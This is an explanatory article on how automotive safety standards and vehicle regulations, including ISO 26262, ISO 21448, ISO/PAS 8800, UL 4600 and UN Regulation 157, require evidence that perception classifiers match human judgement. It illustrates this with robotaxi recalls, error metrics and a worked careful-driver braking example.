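# How safety standards require evidence that perception classifiers match human expectations

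## Perception classifiers, safety cases and what "human expectations" can mean

A perception classifier is software that assigns categories to what a machine's sensors pick up. For example, it might label part of a camera image as a pedestrian or a cluster of laser returns as a parked van. The term also covers detectors, which report where an object is as well as what it is. The software learns to tell a pedestrian from a van by training on many examples, rather than following rules written by hand. Driverless cars rely on these classifiers, as do autonomous aircraft and robots.

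Safety standards (for road vehicles, mainly ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600) require manufacturers to argue, with evidence, that their machines are acceptably safe. For a perception classifier, much of that argument depends on whether its answers are correct, and in practice "correct" mostly means what a competent person would say about the same scene. This criterion is hard to write down, and people mean different things by it.

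### From sensor data to a list of objects

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated car's operation into four stages: sensing, understanding, decision and action. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) do the sensing. The understanding stage turns their raw data into a description of the traffic situation. The decision stage, which engineers often call the planner, picks a driving strategy, and the action stage carries it out through the brakes, engine and steering.

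The classifier is part of the understanding stage. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb ahead of the car. Some pixels in the camera image change, the radar detects something moving, and the lidar returns a small cloud of points. From the image, the classifier produces a box around the woman and a score for each of its categories, such as a high score for pedestrian and a low one for cyclist. It can only choose from its category list, the fixed set of object types that its developers defined. Other software combines this output with the radar and lidar readings, links the box to the one from the previous frame, and works out how fast the woman is walking. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the result a "world model", which typically contains a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable thing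 around the car. In this design, the planner receives the list but not the camera image, so if the woman is missing from the list, the planner gets no signal to brake for her.

A misperception is any output that differs from the correct description of the scene. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, what class it belongs to and what state it is in, such as its speed. A system can get existence wrong either by missing a real object or by reporting one that isn't there, so there are four kinds of error in total.

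A missed object, or false negative, is the obvious way a classifier can fail to match human expectations. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tested YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector trained on a public image collection, in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. In 25 baseline runs, it detected both adults and children unreliably. When the tests isolated the pedestrian's size, the detector failed systematically on children. A carmaker would not ship this detector as it is, so the result is little evidence of how often real cars miss children, but it shows that misses can be concentrated in one group of people.

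The opposite error is a ghost object, or false positive, which can endanger the drivers behind by making a vehicle brake without reason. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the trucks' automatic emergency braking may "inaccurately identify an object" and stop them unexpectedly.

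A classifier can mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, which matters because the planner will expect a cyclist to move differently. Software can also misclassify an event. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023), the software wrongly registered a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull over, and the car dragged her forward when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

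An earlier Cruise crash, in March 2023, is an example of a wrong position or speed. The car hit the back of an articulated city bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) from that April, the software had detected both sections of the bus as it left a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software kept treating the hidden front section as if it were moving ahead, with the rear section following it, and the car braked too late.

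Cruise attributed this to faulty prediction, and it is debatable whether that counts as a perception error. In real incidents, perception errors are often hard to separate from other errors. Waymo, another robotaxi company, recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, 16 of which came up in its dealings with NHTSA. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS is the automated driving system). An outsider cannot tell from this whether the software failed to detect the chain or the planner mishandled it.

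### What a safety case contains

To train a classifier, developers collect sensor recordings and pay people to label the objects in them. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those labels. The developers then test the classifier on recordings held back from training, scoring its outputs against reference labels that they treat as correct and that many engineers call ground truth. Reference labels usually come from human annotators, but Hoss and colleagues also describe tests in which a second perception system observes the same scene and supplies the labels.

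A test score is meaningful only alongside the conditions in which it was measured. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, certain weather or perhaps only daylight. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety engineers used to rely on a human to stay within those limits, as a pilot does by not taking off into a storm. With no human in charge, the system generally has to detect that it has left its domain and respond safely. Its perception must therefore also recognise the conditions in which its own output is no longer good enough.

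A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the car continuing towards a person in its lane. Safety engineers start from a list of hazards. From this one, they derive the safety goal that the car must brake for people in its path, then requirements on the parts of the car, and eventually a requirement on the classifier, for instance that it must report a pedestrian far enough away for the car to stop.

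A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a safety case that contains the hazards, the safety goals, the path from each goal down to the software requirements, and the results of the checks showing that the software meets them. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. A reader should be able to trace any piece of the software back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

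### Nobody can write down what a pedestrian is

That chain breaks at the classifier. Checking software means comparing it with a specification, which states what the software should do for every input it might get. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as assuming that a component's safety requirements are completely specified, and they ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. It could start with an upright figure with two legs and a height within some range, but exceptions include someone in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and a man bent double behind a pram. People hold categories like this partly as rules and partly as remembered examples, so the rules alone do not fully define them.

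This is also why developers turned to machine learning. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls it "a virtue" of neural networks that they do not need an explicit specification, because this suits them to problems nobody can specify in detail. But it also means the safety engineer has to work without a detailed specification.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training examples cannot serve as the specification, and their reason seems right. A specification covers every possible input, of which there may be infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Those inputs may not represent the road well, and the dangerous cases tend to be the rare ones. Showing that the classifier agrees with its training data also proves little, because training forced that agreement.

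They also tried to measure the damage. ISO 26262 lists 83 methods for developing software, among them ways of verifying it (inspecting the design and code) and ways of testing it (running it). For each of the standard's four risk levels *a*, Salay and Czarnecki computed the share of methods that remain usable under a given handicap:

S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) · R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. R is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. The results below are averages over the four levels.

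| Handicap | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the model | 26% | 97% |

The table treats each handicap separately, but a neural network that detects pedestrians has both. A method that survives both must survive each, so the figures for such a network can be no higher than about 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These figures date from 2018 and depend on Salay and Czarnecki's own assessment of which methods survive. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still starts from the same underlying complaint, that learned modules come without specifications.

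That paper uses a partial substitute called a "perception contract". For each true state of the world, the contract gives a set of outputs wide enough to include whatever the perception module actually produces, at least over some range of environments. Engineers can then reason about the contract instead of the network's internals. This seems well suited to quantities such as distance, where "off by at most half a metre" has a clear meaning. It helps less with categories, because someone must already know the true state, and nobody has managed to define which objects by the road count as pedestrians.

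### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues call the wider problem the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. Much of that intent is never stated, including society's ethical and legal expectations of a driver. For example, a human driver will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle if the road is clear, and the drivers behind expect it, although the written rule forbids it. Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system is complex and unpredictable, and the machine now makes decisions that used to rest on human judgement.

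Machine learning spares developers from writing a specification, since a network can learn behaviour that nobody can spell out. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention without a specification to compare it with.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones of closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the Bay Area events to giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car may well detect every cone without recognizing that the lane is closed, which any driver can tell at a glance from the row of cones. Waymo changed the software and put the cars back on freeways in late June.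 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Nobody was hurt. Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways as a remedy, and on the same day it issued another recall because its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Taking the cars off the freeway is the kind of measure Burton and colleagues describe. Developers narrow the gap by reducing what the system has to do. They restrict it to mapped districts and certain weather, add sensors to cross-check the learned part, and have it stop safely when it is uncertain. Each of these measures either costs money or makes the system less useful. Burton and colleagues also expect that developers will need to amend the specification after release, as they learn how the system behaves in use.

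### Three meanings of "matching human expectations"

If a perception classifier has no specification, the natural substitute is to compare it with people. But matching human expectations can mean giving the label people would give, continuing to work wherever people can still see, or making errors and decisions that people can understand.

The easiest expectation to test is that a classifier gives the same label a person would. Developers count how often its answers agree with the reference labels. The result depends on the quality of those labels, and annotators sometimes disagree. An average can also hide failures. If a test set includes few children, a detector could miss most of them with little effect on its average score.

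A requirement that a classifier match human sight concerns the conditions in which the classifier must work. AMLAS, a guidance framework for building safety cases for learned components, calls for performance requirements, which state what the model should do, and robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions in which it must keep doing it. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that the two should be specified together, because "detect pedestrians" is incomplete without stating how much fog or camera degradation the model must tolerate. Human sight offers a way to set that range, an idea summarized in the title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). This approach is appealing because researchers can measure what people see even where nobody can define what a pedestrian is.

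In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene behind heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to heavy smoke". A person could not have seen through that smoke either, but we expect a driver to notice the smoke and stay out of it.

Being understandable covers both the mistakes a classifier makes and the grounds for its decisions. Burton and colleagues imagine a network that gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one frame, then a 26% chance of being human and a 67% chance of being a road sign in the next, though the two frames look identical to a person. Counting correct labels on single images would not reveal this disturbing change between frames. Salay and Czarnecki note that a reviewer who could read a trained pedestrian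 classifier could spot bad logic in it even without a specification, since "all humans are subject matter experts on pedestrian recognition". Reviewers cannot read a neural network, so they cannot use that expertise to check its logic.

It is less clear how much weight this last demand should carry. An understandable mistake can still kill someone, and Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers make every type of mistake they list for robotaxis. A classifier might make fewer errors than people but make them where no person would. Whether that counts as meeting human expectations depends on which of the three meanings is intended.

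## What UL 4600 and the ISO road-vehicle standards ask for

The main safety standards do not specify which of these meanings applies. They leave developers to work out how good perception must be for the vehicle to be acceptably safe. The safety argument still depends on human judgement, though this usually goes unmentioned, because somebody has to decide what counts as an error.

The documents are not equally binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes full international standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and other documents, such as publicly available specifications and technical reports. In a standard or specification, "shall" marks something a developer must do to claim conformity. Technical reports, and annexes marked "informative", only offer guidance. Even a full standard is voluntary until a regulator or customer requires it.

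### ISO 26262: hazards from faults

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means safety from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. The developer has to show that such faults leave no unreasonable risk. The developer first rates each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avert the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. These are the four risk levels in Salay and Czarnecki's calculation.

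In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied the method to neural networks that perceive the road. They gave misclassifications provoked by an attacker the worst rating for controllability, reasoning that a car at SAE Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. (The SAE scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5, and a Level 4 car drives itself anywhere within its operational design domain.) Controllability accounts for a person only as someone who might intervene, so it sets no standard for what the car should perceive.

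ISO 26262 fits learned perception badly partly because the specification is missing, which, as Hoss and colleagues note, leaves perception testing incomplete. It also fits badly because a misperception often involves no fault. When a detector overlooks a child in a costume, the camera may be working, the chip may have calculated correctly and the code may be what the programmers intended. A hazard analysis can even rate a component QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough to deal with its faults. The rating does not cover how well the component perceives, though engineers sometimes take it to mean that the component is safe.

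The standard still applies to the processor and to the conventional code that runs the network. Hoss and colleagues also see a possible use for its rules on a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will use it. Perception suppliers often work this way.

### ISO 21448: nothing is broken, but the function is not good enough

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the hazards that remain when everything works as designed. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some of these are in the specification, for instance if nobody considered that a stop sign might be on a folding arm at the side of a school bus. Others are in performance, for instance if a detector's range shrinks in heavy rain. A learned classifier is likely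 to have both kinds, and they can be hard to tell apart because there may be no specification clear enough to determine whether the network met it.

An insufficiency can stay harmless until something in the surroundings, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, brings it out. Suppose a network was trained on few examples of backlit pedestrians. This has no effect on most days, but when someone walks in front of a low sun, the network fails to detect him and the car keeps going. Clause 7 of the standard covers the search for such conditions. Hoss and colleagues discuss the standard's 2019 forerunner, which called them "triggering events". They give poor weather and poor-quality reflections as examples and note that developers can reuse each one as a test scenario.

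Under other clauses, the developer sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (clause 6) and changes the design or restricts the function where the car's response is unacceptable (clause 8). Clause 10 covers known scenarios and treats the verification of sensing, planning and actuation separately. Clause 11 covers the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. A developer can only estimate this risk by sampling, for example by driving long distances or generating scenarios in simulation. The same classifier can therefore need evidence that it copes with a known condition such as low sun, and separate evidence that few unidentified hazardous conditions of that kind remain.

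The 2019 version addressed driver assistance only up to Level 2 and, according to Hoss and colleagues, acknowledged that it was probably not sufficient for higher levels. The 2022 standard covers Levels 1 to 5. Pavlitska and colleagues write that it does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. Its Annex D does describe the implications of machine learning, according to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an ISO technical report. That annex is informative, so developers need not follow it.

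ISO 21448 at most implies that perception should match human expectations. It applies to functions for which "proper situational awareness" is essential to safety. The phrase comes from the study of human pilots and operators, but the standard's scope does not require a machine's awareness to reach any human level. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the learned part

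ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. Its introduction states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee a low enough risk, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It focuses instead on how a particular project can build an assurance argument, which is the reasoning part of a safety case, for the AI elements of the car.

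The chain starts with AI safety requirements, in clause 9. Hawkins (2025) summarises the mandatory items in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. Each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of the system's insufficiencies. The developer must also identify the parts of the input space (the range of inputs the system can receive) where the system fails to meet its requirements, and report them to the engineers responsible for the larger system. For example, if a classifier fails in dense fog, the people designing the car's overall behaviour need to know so that they can make the car slow down or stop.

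Clause 11 takes the same approach to data. Developers must define a life cycle for each dataset, identify possible shortcomings in the dataset, analyse how these could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. Each data requirement must be traceable to a requirement on the AI system. For example, if a detector must recognise wheelchair users, a reviewer should be able to trace that requirement to one for how many wheelchair users the images contain.

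Hawkins lists a rule that every test case of an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, though the developer chooses them. Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis based on test results. Clause 14 covers operation after release, when the developer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument, and retrains and re-approves the system.

The specification leaves the vehicle's hazard and risk analysis to other standards. Its scope and introduction set no human benchmark. Human judgement enters through the data that people collect and label. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

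### AMLAS: six stages of argument

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument but leaves its shape open. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, supplies one. It is guidance and has no binding force of its own. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages that run alongside development:

1. **Safety assurance scoping** establishes the system the component belongs to, its role there, the environment and the hazards.
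2. **Requirements assurance** translates the system's safety requirements into requirements on the learned component and shows that the two are equivalent.
3. **Data management assurance** sets requirements for the data that developers use to train, validate and test the model.
4. **Model learning assurance** examines how the developers created the model and whether their choices suit the requirements.
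5. **Model verification assurance** tests the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Model deployment assurance** checks whether the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the working system.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the safety case. The template breaks a general claim, such as "the model meets its safety requirements", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also includes places to record assumptions and context. Developers repeat the stages as needed. If verification finds a condition in which the model fails, they may have to return to stage 2 to change the robustness requirements and to stage 3 to collect more data.

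Paterson and colleagues describe training as a search for a function *h* that approximates *f*, the unknown function that produced the labels. People usually label the data for a road-sign detector, so *f* is in practice the annotators' judgement. This is true whether or not AMLAS mentions human expectations. If the annotators share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot can pass a test against their labels.

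### A worked example: detecting stop signs

Hawkins, one of the developers of AMLAS, follows much the same sequence in the BSI guide, using the example of a detector that finds British stop signs in video from a car's camera. The analysis of the vehicle sets an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses the camera's frame rate and the car's speed and braking to turn this number into requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. It must avoid falsely reporting one in more than 99% of the frames without a sign. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

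Developers cannot easily train a network on a list like this, so Hawkins replaces it with a single measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines precision, the share of reported signs that are real, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision is, roughly, the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and the "mean" is taken over the classes of object. A reported box counts as correct only if it overlaps well enough with the box in the reference label:

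overlap score = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

The replacement is risky, and Hawkins notes that the developer has to justify it. A detector could report 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never report the other 10%. Its precision would be perfect up to a recall of 0.9 and count as zero beyond that, so its average precision would be exactly 0.90, and it would pass. But if the test images are frames of the kind the first requirement covers, it would miss twice as many signs as that requirement allows.

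The detector must keep its score under stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and sign damage, and with up to half of the sign hidden. Hawkins asks for images like those from the car's own camera, only signs found on British roads, equal numbers of each sign, and examples of every workable combination of conditions. But the data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. In the example, the developers remove the signs that do not apply in Britain, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and generate artificial images because few show heavy rain. Annotators must draw each box around the entire sign even when part of it is hidden, so they have to judge where the hidden edge runs, and the detector is scored against that judgement.

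In his example, Hawkins wants to show that the detector is "no less capable" of spotting stop signs in fog than "a competent human driver", though he does not list this aim among the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. To check it, the developers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and find that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This result supports a claim about how much haze the detector tolerates, but comparing it with a driver would need a second experiment to measure how well people recognise stop signs at the same setting.

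### ISO/IEC TR 5469: human judgement by name

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across all industries. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2024 as a technical report, so it contains no requirements. According to the text issued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing methods can show that it is safe. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods as well, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can span several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while, according to the report, the deep learning model itself will probably fall into Class II or III. Developers can therefore make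 a safety case for a perception classifier only if they can find suitable additional methods, which would put it in Class II.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can separate the behaviours of a trained network. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a safeguard against one hazard and test it on its own. Suppose the developers of a classifier add night-time images to reduce the number of pedestrians it misses in the dark. The new images change the same network that recognises cyclists by day, so they may affect its other safeguards. For testing such models, the report suggests four questions:

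- Do the data cover every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis?
- For each risk, do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
- Are there enough data, and are they diverse enough, for each of those situations?
- Do the results stay stable across inputs that "according to human analysis would be classified as belonging to the same group"?

The last question explicitly uses human judgement as the standard. If people would regard two photographs of a pedestrian as the same situation, even though one is slightly darker, the classifier should give both the same answer. This is close to requiring that a machine keep working wherever people can still see. But the criterion doesn't specify whose analysis counts or how much people must agree.

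The report also suggests that one argument for a simulator's realism is that people cannot tell its images from real ones. This is weak evidence for a classifier because, as the report notes in another chapter, changes to an image that people cannot see can completely alter a network's output. A simulated street could look real to every viewer and still differ from a real one in ways that affect the network.

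ISO and IEC have since begun a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements. IEC is also revising IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. It put a draft third edition of the standard's part on definitions to a committee vote between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025).

### UL 4600: a safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is a standard for judging whether the safety case for a complete vehicle that drives without human supervision is coherent. The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed it with the company Edge Case Research. UL (2023) published the current third edition in March of that year.

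The standard works largely through lists of topics, called prompt elements, that a developer must consider in the safety case. The vehicle doesn't have to cope with everything on a list, but the developer must argue that anything left out can be omitted safely. One of UL's examples is a car whose operational design domain excludes snow. The car may still meet a snowfall that nobody forecast, so the developer argues that it can stop in its lane and gives evidence that snow is rare enough there for such stops to be an acceptable risk. Another example in the scope is a fire scene with hoses across the road and a crowd in the street, which seems plausible after Zoox's recall over heavy smoke.

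Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. Hoss and colleagues describe them from the voting version of December 2019, which is almost identical to the first edition, according to the public record of UL (2019). Section 8.4.1 requires the developer to claim that perception provides acceptable functional performance and to support that claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates. The developer may add other relevant metrics, and the standard does not prescribe how to run the tests. The current wording may differ, because the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), lists revised requirements for sensors and object tracking in section 8 among its changes.

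The false negative rate is easy to define:

false negative rate = objects missed / (objects missed + objects detected)

The false positive rate is harder to calculate, because the usual formula divides false alarms by all the cases where nothing was there, and a street scene contains an unlimited number of places without a pedestrian. Developers therefore tend to count false alarms per image, per hour or per kilometre. Both rates also depend on the reference labels. If annotators do not label a person who is mostly hidden behind a van, a detector's failure to detect that person is not recorded as an error. A developer could lower the false negative rate by counting only pedestrians who are near and fully visible. UL 4600 therefore implies a human standard wherever people supply the labels, even though its requirement to report the rates does not mention one.

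Pavlitska and colleagues compare nine documents and credit only UL 4600 with covering all five weaknesses of neural networks on their list: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. A safety case must address each weakness, but the standard sets no limit on how large the weakness can be. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. UL also describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

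Conformity to UL 4600 is voluntary. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, explains the assessment in an unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* from 2021. An independent assessor, who may work for the company being assessed, must audit the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability. Experts from the development team carry out the deeper technical assessment. The company does not have to show the safety case to the public or any third party.

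### The dispute over missing thresholds

If a standard sets no numerical limit, a developer can choose its own. A company that finds its detector misses 3% of pedestrians within 60 metres could then declare 4% acceptable and pass its own test. ISO 21448 calls for acceptance criteria and ISO/PAS 8800 for pass/fail criteria, so the company would have to write its limit down, but neither rule prevents it from choosing a lenient one.

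Traceability gives some protection. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the company to trace the 4% to a safety requirement on the AI system, which would be hard to do for a figure copied from last week's test results. But the developer also decides how much risk the whole vehicle may pose, which is where the chain of requirements starts. UL 4600 explicitly excludes from its scope the question of what level of risk is acceptable to society.

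Koopman replies, in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that the industry has not settled on one technology or one way of testing, so the standard lets companies choose how to reach an acceptable level of safety, but not how to explain that they have reached it. He compares this approach with standards for medical devices such as infusion pumps, where the safety case helps ensure that nobody overlooks a hazard on a known list.

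The stop-sign example supports his claim for components. Requiring a detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames makes sense only for a particular camera, braking distance and rule for combining frames. A car with a detailed map of every stop sign could tolerate a worse detector, and a car that acts on a single frame would need a better one. Even for one car, the figure is ambiguous. A detector that misses signs in a random 5% of frames will detect every sign many times before the car reaches it. A detector that finds nineteen signs in every frame and a twentieth in none also scores 95% if each sign appears in about the same number of frames, but the car may drive past the twentieth without stopping.

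However, variety of design does not justify letting the company set the limit for the whole vehicle, because deaths per mile mean the same thing whatever sensors a car uses. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions existing principles for setting such a limit, including the French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as what already exists. On the road, the comparison would mostly be with human drivers, and some regulators include a model of a competent driver in their approval rules. A standard could also let the developer choose the limit but require the developer to publish it. UL 4600 does not require publication, so a company can conform to it without outsiders learning what error rate it accepted.

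| Document | What the developer argues | Main evidence | Force and status | Human expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults leave no unreasonable risk | Traceable requirements, reviews, tests | Voluntary standard, 2018 edition | Only a person's ability to avert harm |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies leave no unreasonable risk | Triggering conditions; known and unknown scenarios | Voluntary standard, 2022; due for revision | Implied by "proper situational awareness" |
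| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI system meets traceable safety requirements | Dataset analysis, tests with pass/fail criteria, field data | Specification with requirements, 2024; due for revision | Implied through data and labels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No mandatory claim | Data coverage for each risk; stable results | Technical report, 2024; guidance only | Named in the test for stability |
| AMLAS | The learned component is safe in its context | Results of the six stages | University guidance | Implied through labels |
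| UL 4600 | The vehicle is acceptably safe and its perception performs acceptably | At least false negative and false positive rates | Voluntary standard, third edition, 2023 | Implied through labels |

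## Human benchmarks in vehicle approval and aviation rules

UL 4600 is voluntary, but a manufacturer cannot sell a car that a regulator refuses to approve. Road regulators are also more explicit than standards bodies about the human benchmark. Their rules for automated vehicles compare the machine with a "competent and careful" human driver. Aviation regulators mostly examine how the developer built and checked the software.

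In Europe, Japan and many other places, regulators approve vehicles by type. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and its documents to a government authority, which usually relies on a testing organisation called a technical service. If the type passes, the manufacturer can sell every vehicle that conforms to it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so those standards have to be objective enough for a company to tell whether it complies.

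### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car and control its speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can do something else but must take over when prompted. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

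Under its central rule, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex uses a simulation of a competent and careful human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system is expected to avoid it too. The original text described this driver as "a skilled and attentive human driver", according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024).

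The annex covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. It offers two driver models as guidance. The first divides the driver's response into perception, decision and reaction. For a cut-in, timing starts when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars normally wander up to that distance. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

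Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane moves across in front of it at a steady 40 km/h. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. With the model's numbers, the response goes as follows:

| Time since the drift became noticeable | What the model driver has done | Closing speed | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | Recognised the risk | 20 km/h | 2.2 m |
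| 1.15 s | Started to brake | 20 km/h | 6.4 m |
| 1.75 s | Reached full braking | 12 km/h | 9.3 m |
| 2.18 s | Matched the other car's speed | 0 km/h | 10.0 m |

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the drift becomes noticeable. The cars do not touch if the gap is 10.5 metres, but at 9 metres they collide at about 14 km/h, and the model classifies the crash as unpreventable.

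The main text of the regulation has its own rule for cut-ins, which is binding and uses a later reference point, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point and

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second and the time is in seconds. This is the time a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². In the example it comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres.

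This rule can require more than the model driver could manage. Suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide, starts from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves sideways quickly, at 1.5 metres per second. If the gap was 9 metres when the drift became noticeable, roughly 6 metres remain at the reference point. The system must avoid a crash here, even though the model driver would have crashed. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

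### Does the model resemble a real driver?

The second model simulates a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. In the same example, this driver starts to brake gently, after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, if the other car begins to move across anywhere within about 42 metres. The driver in the first model does not treat the other car as a danger until a collision is less than two seconds away, or about 11 metres in this example. Both models are supposed to represent a competent and careful driver, and the regulation lets a manufacturer take guidance from either.

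The results are sensitive to the values used in the models. If attentive people took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of 1.15, the first model's driver would need almost 2 metres more in the example, and some crashes that now count as preventable would no longer do so. According to the annex, the first model's values reflect how attentive drivers behave "with ADAS" (in cars with driver assistance). If the assistance helps, this sets a higher standard than an unaided driver would.

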